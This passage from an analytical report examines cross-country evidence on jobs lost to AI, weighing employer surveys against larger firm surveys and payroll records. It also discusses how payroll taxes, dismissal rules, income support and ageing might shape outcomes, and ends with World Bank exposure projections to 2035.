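| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard, worker survey and official records | November 2022 to December 2024 | None among chatbot users or workplaces that encouraged use | Average effects above 2% ruled out | No clear effect |
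| United Kingdom | Klein Teeselink, employment by seniority | Published in 2025 | Junior staff | A fall, through less hiring | – |
| Finland | Kauhanen and co-authors, population records | First two years after ChatGPT | None found | Small and not significant | – |
| EU | Aldasoro and colleagues, firm survey and accounts | Published in January 2026 | None found | No fall in firms' employment | – |
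| EU and United States | Bagnoli and colleagues, online résumés at large firms | October 2022 to October 2025 | Early-career staff in more exposed occupations | Relative declines of similar size in both regions | – |

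## What employers say about AI-related job cuts and hiring

Employment records can't yet be used to rank countries by jobs lost to AI, and none of the main studies covers Japan. Employer surveys seem to fill both gaps. The most widely repeated ranking, from a survey of 935 executives by the American investment bank Morgan Stanley, puts the United Kingdom first for job losses and Japan second. The survey asked how AI had changed the executives' workforces over the previous 12 months.

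### Where the ranking comes from

Morgan Stanley's *AI’s Impact Accelerates* (2026) describes a survey of five industries in which the bank's analysts expected AI to have large effects soon: consumer staples retailing (such as supermarkets), property, transport, healthcare equipment and services, and cars. The survey focused on companies that had been adopting AI for at least a year, according to the bank's podcast *AI at Work*. On average, executives said AI had eliminated 11% of jobs and left another 12% unfilled, while new hires added 18%. The bank puts the net loss at 4% rather than 5%, presumably because of rounding.

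The article gives a national figure only for the United States. Bloomberg's Irina Anghel reported all five net figures in January 2026, and ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* gave the underlying cuts and hires. The net change is hires minus jobs cut or left unfilled.

| Country | Cut or left unfilled | Hired | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23% | 15% | −8% |
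| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | disputed | disputed | −2% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% |

For Australia, ITPro gives 24% and 20%, the same as for Germany, which would make the net change −4%. Anghel's −2% is the better figure because it comes from the original news report, and ITPro may have repeated the German numbers by mistake. The average for all the countries doesn't show which figure is right, because it rounds to −4% either way if the countries are weighted equally.

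British firms hired fewer people than German or Japanese ones but didn't cut more jobs. The UK therefore ranks last because of its hiring figures, and it isn't clear what those include. Many firms hire 15% to 20% of their workforce in an ordinary year to replace people who leave. If some executives counted this routine recruitment, the low British figure may partly reflect a weak year for hiring in general.

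### Why a loss of 8% isn't 8% of British jobs

The 8% applies to the surveyed firms, but people often repeat it as a fact about the whole country. For example, a post on the website of the IET, a British engineering institution, begins by stating that the UK is losing more jobs to AI than its international peers.

If firms like those in the survey employed 10% of British workers, a net loss of 8% at these firms would be 0.8% of all jobs, or about 270,000 in a workforce of 34 million. If the 8% applied to the entire workforce, the loss would be 2.7 million jobs in a year. The number of employees on British payrolls fell by 74,000 over a year, from all causes, according to official figures quoted by Pound Sterling Live in 2026.

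Surveying only firms that already use AI also distorts the comparison between countries. If such firms employed 10% of workers in the UK but 5% in Japan, where fewer people use AI, the national losses would be 0.8% and 0.35%. The UK's loss would then be more than twice Japan's, even though the two countries had almost the same result in the survey.

### Small samples and a second survey

If Morgan Stanley surveyed equal numbers of executives in each country, its sample of 935 included about 187 per country, or 37 per industry within each country. The margin of error depends on how much firms' answers vary. If they typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, chance alone could easily move the gap between two countries by 4 points in either direction. A 1-point gap between the UK and Japan could then easily be due to chance, but the 10-point gap between the UK and the United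 States would be too large to explain that way.

Even a large gap between countries might come from the mix of firm sizes in each sample. Morgan Stanley found a net gain of 4% at firms with fewer than 49 employees and a net loss of 15% at those with 501 to 1,000. Suppose two countries' samples contain only these two kinds of firm, and the larger firms make up 60% of one sample and 30% of the other. The averages would be −7.4% and −1.7%, even though firms of the same size behave identically in both countries.

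Morgan Stanley's second survey covered banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Pound Sterling Live reports that these firms cut 12% of jobs, left 15% unfilled and made new hires equal to 22%, for a net loss of 5%. The UK had a net loss of 6% of jobs, while Germany had a net gain of 1%.

British firms did worse than average in both surveys, but the gap shrank from 4 points to 1. Germany went from a loss to a gain when the bank surveyed different industries. The ranking therefore depends on which industries the bank chooses, and the second survey gives little reason to think that the UK is unusual.

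### A larger survey finds much smaller losses

A survey run with central banks is the best check on these percentages. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. The average reported effect on employment was −0.14% in the UK, −0.09% in the United States, +0.07% in Germany and +0.32% in Australia.

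The British figure would be about 48,000 jobs in a workforce of 34 million. It is less than a fiftieth of Morgan Stanley's 8%, even though it covers a period three times as long. Some difference is natural, because Yotzov and colleagues surveyed firms across the economy, including those that don't use AI. But 61% of firms in their British panel already used some form of AI in early 2025, so firms with a year's experience of it aren't a tiny minority. Transport is one of Morgan Stanley's five industries, and British transport and storage firms reported a loss of only 0.4% over the three years.

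The way Yotzov and colleagues recorded the answers can't explain the gap either. Executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted any cut of more than 5% as 7.5%, which would understate very deep cuts. But 89% of the British answers, weighted by employment, were "no impact". For the average loss to be 8%, the other firms would have had to lose nearly three-quarters of their staff.

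How the surveys recruit respondents may matter more. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys aimed at groups such as senior executives can attract impostors, who made up up to 80% of respondents in earlier research. Their American and British panels are unpaid, and the teams confirm executives' positions before recruiting them by telephone. Morgan Stanley doesn't describe in its article how it found or checked its respondents, so it is unclear whether impostors affected its results. The central-bank survey is much more credible on the size of the losses.

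### Why a balance of firms isn't a percentage of jobs

*The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) covers Japan, which the central-bank survey leaves out. It uses a survey by the financial information company S&P Global, with data as of November 2025, and reports the percentage of firms that added staff because of AI minus the percentage that reduced staff because of it. This balance was −5 points worldwide, −6 in the UK, −2 in Germany and +9 in Italy, and broadly neutral in Japan. Outside the rich countries, it was positive in Brazil, neutral in India and negative in mainland China.

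A balance counts firms without regard to how many jobs each one adds or cuts. Suppose 100 firms employ 100 people each.

- If eight firms cut 2 jobs each and two firms add 2 jobs each, the balance is −6 points and employment falls by 0.12%.
- If the eight firms cut 30 jobs each instead, the balance is still −6 points, but employment falls by 2.4%.
- If five firms cut 30 jobs each and five add 2 jobs each, the balance is zero, but employment falls by 1.4%.

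Japanese firms told S&P Global that they had cut administrative, call-centre, translation and web-content jobs, but that growth in data and machine-learning jobs had offset the cuts. A neutral balance therefore doesn't prove that Japan has lost no jobs to AI, nor does it refute Morgan Stanley's −7%, which applies to a narrower group of firms.

Still, the result weakens the claim that Japan is among the countries hit hardest. Japan did better than Germany in this survey, whereas Germany did better in Morgan Stanley's. Only 19.6% of Japanese firms planned to invest in AI in the following year, compared with 51.2% in the UK and 64.1% in Germany. Job losses at the few Japanese firms that use AI heavily could be real but barely noticeable in the country as a whole.

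The table compares the four sets of results. A dash means that there is no comparable published figure.

| Country | Morgan Stanley, first survey: jobs, 12 months | Morgan Stanley, second survey: jobs, 12 months | Yotzov and colleagues: jobs, 3 years | De Lima and colleagues: balance of firms, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −8% | −6% | −0.14% | −6 points |
| Japan | −7% | – | – | about 0 |
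| Germany | −4% | +1% | +0.07% | −2 points |
| Australia | −2% | – | +0.32% | – |
| United States | +2% | – | −0.09% | – |
| Italy | – | – | – | +9 points |

The UK has the lowest figure in every column, so one unusual sample does not explain its poor position. Labour costs may partly explain it. But the surveys give no consistent estimate of UK job losses, and small differences between countries mean little. S&P Global's balance for all firms (−5 points) is less negative than its balances for manufacturers (−7) and service firms (−6), although a simple average of those two would fall between them.

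### Firms that credit AI for other cuts

In all these surveys, executives have to judge whether AI caused a change in jobs as well as count the jobs. An executive knows how many people the firm let go but has to guess how many it would have kept without AI. If sales were also falling, it may be unclear how many of the cuts were due to AI.

Employers also have a motive to attribute job cuts to AI, because investors may see such cuts as a sign of efficiency but see cuts due to weak sales as a sign of trouble. According to Pound Sterling Live, Morgan Stanley notes that European stock markets have increasingly rewarded firms that make lasting headcount cuts. Invezz's *AI-driven job cuts accelerate globally as UK becomes early warning* reports the Yale Budget Lab's suggestion that many companies may be using AI as cover for cuts they made for other reasons. ITPro reports that the consultancy Oxford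 Economics reached a similar view and found no sign that firms were replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

Morgan Stanley's results by industry fit this suspicion. Car companies had the largest net loss in the first survey, at 10%, and property firms gained 1%. Carmakers were also facing American tariffs and Chinese competition, which probably explain much of their loss. The average loss was only slightly larger in the second survey, even though AI can do far more of the work in banks and software companies than in car factories.

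De Lima and colleagues conclude that AI can't be the only reason large companies have cut jobs, and that other factors often mattered at least as much. They found that 994 of the roughly 1,200 large companies in a global share index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, while 153 had more. Yet among large firms in their survey, the share that reported losing jobs because of AI was just 8 percentage points higher than the share that reported gaining them.

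Some firms give specific accounts of AI replacing workers. Salesforce, an American software company, cut its customer-support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 after AI agents took over roughly half of its customer interactions, according to Invezz. IBM replaced several hundred human-resources jobs with chatbots but added jobs in other areas. A count of AI-related cuts would include the jobs IBM eliminated but not the ones it added.

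The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 to AI, or about 0.03% of US employment. This figure is a poor measure of displacement because it may include cuts that firms wrongly blame on AI, and it leaves out posts they never fill and AI-related cuts they explain in other ways. Amazon, for example, attributed its 2025 redundancies to reducing bureaucracy, so a count based on its explanation would exclude them even if AI also played a part.

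### What firms expect over the next three years

Firms in the central-bank survey expect AI to matter much more in future, lowering their employment by an average of 0.7% over three years, with the largest falls in the UK (1.4%) and the United States (1.2%). Across the four countries, that would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. Most firms (63%) still expect no effect. American employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

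The World Bank asked a similar question in its 2026 firm surveys and got the opposite answer. American firms expected AI to increase their number of employees by about 6% over three years, and firms in the six developing countries expected an average increase of about 7%. The two surveys of American firms therefore differ by about 7 percentage points over three years.

Firm size could explain much of this. De Lima and colleagues found that small firms expected AI to create jobs in 2026, with a balance of +3 points, while large firms had a balance of −13. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each and each expects to hire one more person, while a tenth firm with 910 workers expects to cut 2% of its staff. The ten firms' average answer is a gain of 8.8%, but total employment would fall by 0.9%. Yotzov and colleagues weighted their American answers by employment, so large firms counted for more.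 If the World Bank's average weights firms more equally, small firms could dominate it.

The form of the question also affects the results. Firms in the World Bank's survey gave a percentage, so a shop with five workers that hoped to hire one more would report a gain of 20%. In the central-bank survey, the same answer would count as 7.5%. Some owners may also have reported all the growth they hoped for, since it is hard to separate out the part due to AI.

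In the World Bank's figures, American firms expected nearly as much hiring as firms in the six developing countries, so the figures don't indicate that only employers in rich countries are planning cuts. But the surveys leave out the smallest businesses, and firms' expectations concern their own use of AI, not their foreign customers' use of it.

### What surveys add to employment records

Employers can say how they plan to reduce staff before any jobs are lost. British firms that expected AI to reduce their employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Morgan Stanley's respondents reported the most cuts and unfilled posts at the early-career level. Both findings are consistent with the American and Danish records, in which reduced hiring of young people accounts for most of the decline.

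Surveys that repeat the same question can also quickly detect changes in employers' expectations. The job reduction that British firms expected from AI over three years grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% by the following winter. Firms in these panels have a good record of forecasting their own employment a year ahead, though forecasting AI's share of the change is harder. Payroll records can later show whether a forecast of total headcount was wrong, but they don't show how many jobs AI removed.

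Executives may also miss job losses. The early Danish adopters ended up with fewer employees than expected largely because they hired less, and a manager whose firm grew more slowly could honestly answer that AI had no effect on jobs. The tiny effects in the central-bank survey are therefore compatible with some losses that employers haven't noticed. Payroll records are better for measuring such losses.

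The surveys give two figures for Japan, an alarming percentage from perhaps 190 executives and a neutral balance. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year. The Bank of Japan already surveys thousands of firms every quarter, and adding those questions to its survey would allow a much fairer comparison with the United Kingdom and the United States.

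## Labour costs, job protection and ageing populations

In Morgan Stanley's first survey, British firms said AI had raised their productivity by an average of 11.5%. American firms reported almost the same gain, according to Insurance Journal (2026), yet they added jobs on balance while British firms lost them. If these answers are accurate, employers in the two countries used similar productivity gains differently.

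National conditions can affect whether a firm adopts AI, whether it lays off or reassigns the staff whose tasks AI takes over, whether new jobs appear, and what happens to people who lose work. The table separates what researchers have measured from what is still conjecture.

| Condition | Main example | What it could change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wages and payroll taxes | United Kingdom | Adoption, cuts | Measured for robots and office technology, conjecture for AI |
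| Strict dismissal rules | Germany | Adoption, cuts or redeployment | Measured link with lower AI use, conjecture for AI job losses |
| Works councils | Germany | Adoption, cuts or redeployment | Conjecture |
| Fast growth | United States | New jobs | Conjecture |
| Strong income support | Denmark | What happens to people who lose work | Conjecture for AI |
| Ageing and labour shortages | Japan | Adoption, redeployment | Age measured against AI use in the EU, conjecture for Japan |
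| Non-regular contracts | Japan | Which workers firms cut | Conjecture for AI |

### British payroll taxes and wages

In April 2025 the British government raised employer National Insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8% to 15%. It also lowered the salary threshold for the tax from £9,100 to £5,000, according to HRreview's *Three in five UK businesses say April tax hikes ‘will hurt hiring’*. The table shows the effect on three jobs, leaving out pension contributions and the allowance that offsets part of the rise for eligible employers.

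| Annual pay | Tax before | Tax after | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9,100 | £0 | £615 | 6.8% |
| £30,000 | £2,884 | £3,750 | 2.6% |
| £60,000 | £7,024 | £8,250 | 1.8% |

City AM's *Cost of hiring graduates shot up after Reeves’ tax raids* reports an estimate that the tax change made entry-level workers 7% more expensive to hire. That is about the most the tax could add to the cost of any job, so the estimate fits part-time work much better than a full-time graduate post.

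The UK's adult minimum wage rose 34% between April 2022 and April 2026, while average earnings rose 24%, according to *Is the minimum wage to blame for falling youth employment?* (Cominetti, 2026). It will rise another 3.9% in April 2027, to £13.21 an hour, according to *UK Sets 2027 Minimum Wage at £11.27* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Higher labour costs can lead a firm to choose AI when an employee and the software cost nearly the same. Suppose a system could do the work of an employee on £30,000 for £33,300 a year. Employing that person cost £32,884 a year before the tax rise, slightly less than the system, and now costs £33,750, slightly more. If the system cost £5,000, the tax rise would make no difference, because the firm would have bought it anyway.

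Studies of older technology show that employers invest more in it when minimum wages rise. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders. A 10% higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average, so if 100 factories in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would with the higher wage. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* found that American workplaces spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year on information technology in the three years after large minimum-wage rises. Employment fell slightly, and it fell more where employers had more to gain from automation.

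Neither result applies easily to AI, because the jobs most exposed to it often pay well above the minimum wage. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a summary of a patent study, reports that rising wages also encourage the invention of automation technology, but the researchers say the link between high-skill wages and AI still needs study. The evidence on British employers is mostly testimony. In City AM's *Tax hikes push firms to automate jobs, says top UK recruiter*, the UK and Ireland head of the recruitment firm Hays says that wage and tax pressures are leading employers to explore automation and offshoring.

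The tax alone is also too small to explain the British survey results. The UK's official forecaster assumes that a 1% rise in labour costs lowers demand for labour by 0.4% (Evans, 2026, *Should we pay employers to take people on?*). On that assumption, a 2.6% rise would cut demand by about 1%, far less than the 8% net loss in Morgan Stanley's first survey.

The Decision Maker Panel, a Bank of England survey of executives, shows a larger apparent effect. In the three months to November 2025, employment fell by 4.5% at firms that said they had cut staff because of the tax, and grew by about 2.1% at firms that said they had not. The 6.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the tax, because firms with falling sales already had more reason to cut staff. Some may have blamed the tax for cuts they would have made anyway, just as others may have blamed AI.

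The pattern of job advertisements also suggests a cause besides the tax, which raised costs most for low-paid, part-time jobs. In *Canaries in the column?*, Schlicht (2026) found that online advertisements fell by 15% in the third of British occupations most exposed to AI and by 6% in the least exposed third. Advertisements for customer service jobs fell by 23%. The overall decline in vacancies also began in 2022, well before the tax rise. Schlicht thinks it is too early to attribute the difference between occupations to AI, because firms were also correcting for overhiring after the pandemic and adjusting to remote work.

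Checking whether jobs disappear through departures or reduced hiring could help tell the two causes apart. When Sweden cut payroll tax for workers under 26 from 31% to 15% in 2007, youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, mostly because employers kept existing staff, according to Tax Policy Associates' *Future Jobs roadmap* (2026). If a tax rise works the same way in reverse, many of the losses should come from more people leaving or losing their jobs. British firms, by contrast, expect AI to reduce employment mainly through reduced hiring.

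### Can faster growth explain the American result?

A firm that can sell more has a reason to keep workers whose time AI saves. If each worker produces 11.5% more, the firm needs to sell 11.5% more to keep everyone busy. This is the productivity effect in the task model, and it works through job creation, not adoption.

If growth alone explained why the American firms in the survey added staff while the British firms cut them, the difference in output growth would have to be implausibly large. With productivity up 11.5%, an 8% fall in British staff means that output grew by 2.6% (0.92 × 1.115 = 1.026), while a 2% rise in American staff means that it grew by 13.7%. The American firms would have had to grow 11 percentage points more in a single year.

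Between 2019 and 2024 the American economy grew by roughly 12% after inflation and the British economy by about 4%, a difference of less than two percentage points a year. Growth may well explain some of the contrast between the surveyed firms, though an American software company may depend more on sales abroad than on growth at home. Most of the contrast must have other causes, including errors in the survey answers, since executives find it hard to measure AI's effect on productivity.

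Easy dismissal might help growth create jobs, because employers take less risk in hiring people they can later dismiss. An American worker with four years in a job has no general legal right to paid notice or severance. The OECD average is 1.3 months of notice and 1.1 months of severance pay, according to *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026). But British rules are also fairly light by OECD standards, so dismissal law does not convincingly explain the gap between the United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries furthest apart in the first survey.

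### German dismissal rules and AI use

Germany is one of eight OECD countries that always require an employer to consult a third party, or get its permission, before dismissing even one permanent employee for economic reasons. Many German workplaces also have a works council elected by employees. The employer must hear the council's views before every dismissal, and firms with more than 20 employees must negotiate with it over major restructuring and compensation for those affected. Councils also have a say over technology that can monitor staff, and can call in an expert when the firm introduces AI.

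These rights could slow adoption, or lead a firm to retrain a claims clerk it might otherwise have dismissed. But councils could also make adoption easier, because employees who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to resist new software. How much this has changed the number of German jobs lost to AI is conjecture.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, provide direct evidence on how dismissal rules in general relate to AI use. They studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Strict rules should matter most in industries where workers come and go quickly, because firms there adjust their workforces more often. They therefore tested whether these industries lagged further behind others in AI use in countries with strict rules than in countries with light ones.

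In high-turnover industries, strict job protection rules were associated with fewer firms using at least three types of AI, but there was no statistically significant link with the share of firms using none. The difference matters for job losses because a firm that has tried one chatbot is less likely to cut jobs than one that has rebuilt its work around several AI systems. The method compares industries within countries, so it can't show how much strict rules lower AI use in a country as a whole.

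Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, used a survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond. After controlling for factors such as firm size, industry and productivity, firms were 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI for each one-unit increase in the OECD's index of the strictness of collective-dismissal rules. The differences between countries were largest among big firms, where reorganisation affects the most people. In the Netherlands, restructuring costs about 2.6 years' pay for each worker affected.

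Canton argues that dismissal rules affect AI adoption because firms have to reorganise work around AI, whereas they can add other technologies without much disruption. Cloud computing had almost no link with the rules, which supports his argument. But the link was just as strong for digital security (−9.9 points) as for AI, and firms hardly need to dismiss anyone to improve their digital security. Countries with strict rules may therefore differ in some other way that slows the spread of technology.

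Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) studied 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that stricter dismissal rules went with lower adoption of industrial robots. The AI studies found a similar link, so the relationship between strict rules and slower adoption is fairly consistent, although none of these studies measured jobs lost to AI.

Slower adoption doesn't necessarily mean fewer lost jobs. In the theoretical model behind Canton's research, summarised in the European Commission's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), some firms that adopt new technology expand and others shrink, and rules that discourage adoption prevent both.

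### Does job protection save jobs or shut out newcomers?

TUAC (2026), which represents trade unions at the OECD, argues that strict job protection mostly makes employment steadier. It cites research in which stricter protection reduced both hiring and job destruction, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Protection can also encourage training, because a firm that expects to keep a worker has more reason to teach them to work with AI.

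Critics reply that the benefits and costs fall on different people. Georgieff reviews many studies in which dismissal rules reduced layoffs, but also reduced hiring and voluntary resignations. Strict rules can also lead employers to replace permanent jobs with temporary ones, which are easy to end and give firms less reason to train workers. Temporary contracts cover about 15% to 16% of employees in Italy, Portugal and Spain, where dismissal rules are strict, compared with 12% across the EU countries in the OECD. All three countries have also tightened their rules on temporary contracts, which are still common.

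Which side is right depends partly on how quickly AI reduces the need for staff. Suppose 8% of a firm's employees leave each year.

- If AI lets the firm manage with 4% fewer people, it can fill half of its vacancies and dismiss no one. Even a complete ban on dismissals would not save any jobs.
- If AI lets it manage with 20% fewer, a firm that can dismiss people easily may shrink within a year. A firm that can't would need about two and a half years of hiring no one.

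In the second case, protection does preserve jobs for a while and gives employees time to retrain, but it also keeps newcomers out of the firm for longer. Strict rules also make employees less likely to resign, which could extend the wait further.

The AI effects that researchers have found so far seem to come mainly through reduced hiring. Even in the United States, where employers can dismiss people easily, the shortfall in young workers came from less hiring, and early-career employment fell by similar amounts at large American and European firms. New entrants can evidently bear the job losses even where the law does little to protect existing staff, so European job protection should not be blamed for a pattern that is just as visible in the United States. It is still unclear whether protection makes matters worse for newcomers, and the question will matter more if AI starts to replace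 staff faster than they leave.

### Income support in Denmark and in poorer countries

Denmark combines fairly easy dismissal with generous unemployment insurance and help finding work, an arrangement known as flexicurity. Insured workers can receive up to 90% of their former pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, often at about half of former pay.

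Income support mainly affects what happens after a job is gone. A dismissed Danish bookkeeper has more time to find suitable work than an American one, and a new Danish graduate can claim benefits at a lower rate without having worked. American unemployment insurance normally requires previous earnings, so a graduate who can't find a job gets nothing from it. This difference matters if AI mostly removes entry-level openings.

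Strong support could also increase the number of jobs cut. Canton suggests that flexicurity makes firms more willing to adopt AI, because society bears part of the cost of reorganisation. Denmark leads the EU in AI use by firms, which fits his argument, but its firms also have other advantages, such as long experience with digital tools. The small Danish firms that adopted AI early ended up with fewer staff than expected despite income support, which was never meant to prevent job cuts.

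The ILO estimates that about 86% of people in high-income countries had at least one form of social protection in 2023, compared with fewer than 10% in low-income countries. Both figures include pensions and child benefits, so they overstate how many people would receive income support after losing a job.

Many developing countries rely on severance pay from employers instead of unemployment insurance. Severance pay may help a bank clerk who loses a formal job, if her employer has the money and obeys the law, but it doesn't help a graduate whom the bank would otherwise have hired as a clerk.

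### Does Japan's labour shortage protect its workers?

Japan's population is ageing and its employers struggle to recruit. In 2024 there were about 1.25 job openings for every applicant, and unemployment was about 2.5%. The optimistic view is that AI will do the work employers can't hire people for. The opposing view is that a shortage gives employers a stronger reason to automate, and that they will then use the software in jobs people still want.

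Suppose a company needs 100 clerks but can find only 95. If AI does the work of five clerks, it fills the gap and no one loses a job. If it does the work of 15, the company has ten more clerks than it needs. A labour shortage can offset only as many job losses as there are vacancies, and nothing limits AI to that number.

National averages also don't show which occupations are short of workers. Japan badly needs care workers, builders and drivers, but clerical work, which AI is most likely to replace, already has more than two applicants for every opening. A 50-year-old clerk can't easily become a builder, and may not want a lower-paid job as a carer.

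Economic theory doesn't support the claim that a labour shortage is enough to protect workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI always raises output per worker but raises wages only if it complements labour. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall. Even when wages rise, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital.

There is some evidence that ageing speeds automation, but most of it concerns robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more industrial robots. For AI, Cette and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the EU: industries with more workers aged 25 to 49 used more AI, while those with more workers under 25 or over 50 used less. This pattern was weaker in industries highly exposed to AI, so it may not apply well to Japanese banks or insurers. Cette and colleagues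 also cite a Japanese study which found that companies were more likely to adopt AI if their chief executive was under 50.

Japan's low AI use fits the EU pattern better than the claim that the labour shortage has already accelerated adoption. That could change, since AI use in Japan is rising quickly. A shortage may also speed adoption while reducing the harm from each job that AI replaces, in which case both sides would be partly right. No study has yet measured the net effect in Japan.

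Japan's division between regular and non-regular staff could determine who loses work. Regular employees usually have open-ended contracts, and Japanese courts expect employers to consider transfers and a hiring freeze before making them redundant. Large companies have also long moved regular staff between departments. Non-regular staff, about 37% of employees in 2024, include part-time, fixed-term and agency workers. Employers can often let a fixed-term contract expire without renewing it.

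A company that automates its accounts department might therefore move a regular employee to sales and let a contract worker go. It could also offer older regular staff money to leave. According to Georgieff, Japan is one of the countries where workers who resign or agree to leave can receive unemployment benefits without special penalties, which makes such deals an alternative to dismissal. A count of Japanese dismissals would miss both the expired contract and the agreed departure. Researchers could test this account with records that separate workers by type of contract, but so far it is a plausible conjecture.

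### The IMF's preparedness index

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index combines many of these conditions into one score. Its four parts are digital infrastructure; human capital and labour-market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. The second part includes years of schooling, how easily people move between jobs, and the share of the population with a social safety net. When the IMF introduced the index in 2024, it scored 125 countries, and Singapore, the United States and Denmark scored highest.

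You can't tell from a high score whether to expect more or fewer job losses, because good digital infrastructure makes it easier for firms to adopt AI and cut jobs, while good schooling helps workers find other jobs. The United States and Denmark both score near the top although they treat people who lose their jobs very differently, so the total doesn't show one of the differences that matter most here.

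The index is closely related to the *Global Automation Atlas* measure of AI's role in exposed tasks, but much of that link reflects national income. It is a reasonable summary of the conditions for using AI, but it has not been shown to predict job losses.

### Why a handful of countries can't settle the cause

Something distinctive about each country seems to explain its survey result, but such explanations would sound just as reasonable if some of the results were reversed. The UK raised payroll taxes, Japan is ageing, Germany has works councils and the United States is growing faster. Yet people would have credited Japan's labour shortage if Japan had gained jobs, and blamed Germany's rigid labour market if Germany had lost the most.

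With results from only four countries, a baseline and the effects of any three factors can fit the data perfectly, as long as the factors don't duplicate one another. Irrelevant factors such as rainfall and length of coastline would fit just as well, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the factors matter. Adding Denmark doesn't help much, because it also differs from the other four in size, taxes and mix of firms.

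German firms reported a net job loss in Morgan Stanley's first survey and a net gain in the second. Both groups of firms were under the same dismissal law, so the law alone cannot explain the different results. The UK did badly in both surveys, but Pound Sterling Live reports that Morgan Stanley identified no single reason. In the second survey, British firms also reported higher productivity gains than average (10.3% against 9.6%), so more intensive use of AI might explain their job losses just as plausibly as labour costs.

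Comparisons within a country are more informative because they hold most national conditions constant. The study of American factories used state borders, the study of Swedish payroll tax used an age limit, and Cette and colleagues used differences between industries. British tax rules allow a similar comparison. Employers generally pay no National Insurance on staff under 21, so the April 2025 rise increased the cost of employing a 21-year-old but not a 20-year-old in the same job.

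If higher labour costs lead firms to replace people with AI, employment should have fallen among 21-year-olds relative to 20-year-olds, and by more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs. Few 20-year-olds have graduate jobs, so the test would work best for call centres and clerical work. Minimum-wage rates also change at 21, so researchers would need to separate the two effects. Even so, they would learn more about labour costs and AI from this test than from another ranking of five countries.

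## Projections to 2035

Rich countries use AI more than developing countries do today, and they are more exposed to it because AI is better at office work than at manual work. The World Bank has modelled how far exposure and use might rise by 2035. In the scenarios it considers most likely, the gap between rich and developing countries widens on both. Developing countries would become much more exposed if AI became able to do manual work, but their job losses might still come later.

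The World Bank presents the scenarios as illustrations. They project how many jobs AI could affect and how many people will use it, so estimating job losses from them requires a further assumption about what employers will do.

### How exposure could grow

The exposure scenarios use data from 48 countries, 18 of them high-income. About a third of jobs in the high-income countries are now exposed to AI, about twice the share in the other countries. The World Bank ranked occupations by exposure score and assumed that a fixed percentage of those not yet exposed would become exposed each year.

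| Scenario | Assumption | Exposed jobs in developing countries, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year | 25% |
| Moderate progress with a shift in jobs | The same, while developing countries move towards rich countries' mix of occupations | Just above 30% |
| Advanced progress | 10% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year | Over 50% |

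The yearly percentage applies only to occupations that are not yet exposed. If 28% of occupations are exposed now, the advanced scenario adds 10% of the other 72%, or 7.2 percentage points, in the first year and 10% of the remaining 64.8% in the second. After ten years, the exposed share is 1 − 0.72 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 75%. In the moderate scenario, where the yearly rate is 2.5%, it is about 44%.

Those figures are shares of occupations, and each occupation counts once regardless of how many people it employs. Suppose a developing country has 100 occupations, of which 28 are exposed to AI. These are mostly office jobs and employ 16% of workers. If another 47 occupations, employing 36% of workers, become exposed, AI could affect 75% of occupations but only 52% of jobs. The other 25 occupations employ nearly half the workforce because they include smallholder farming.

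The result therefore depends heavily on which occupations become exposed next. The ranking reflects what generative AI can do with text, speech and images, so farm and building work is near the bottom. Better robots might expose occupations in a different order, such as warehouse packers before hairdressers, or one big farming occupation before a dozen small office ones. Exposure in a poor country could then jump within a few years.

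In the advanced scenario, rich countries would probably still have a larger share of their jobs exposed than developing countries, but the ratio between the two shares would be smaller. If the shares reached 75% in rich countries and 50% in developing ones, the ratio would fall from about 2 to 1.5, although the gap would widen from about 16 percentage points to 25. Developing countries would have roughly three times as many exposed jobs because they have far more people.

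The scenarios can't be used to rank individual countries. Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*, describe the employment data as two sets of figures, one for high-income countries and one for all others. The scenarios therefore have no separate projections for Japan and the United Kingdom in the first group, or for India and Mali in the second.

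### A rapid move into office work

The scenario with a shift in jobs assumes that developing countries will have the same mix of occupations as today's rich countries within 40 years. At a steady pace, they would close a quarter of the gap by 2035. For India to do so relative to the United States, the share of its workers who are managers, professionals, technicians or clerks would have to rise from 14% to about 26%. Between 2012 and 2023, the share of employment in the industries most exposed to AI rose by at most 2.5 percentage points in developing countries. That figure covers industries rather than occupations, but the assumed pace still looks very fast.

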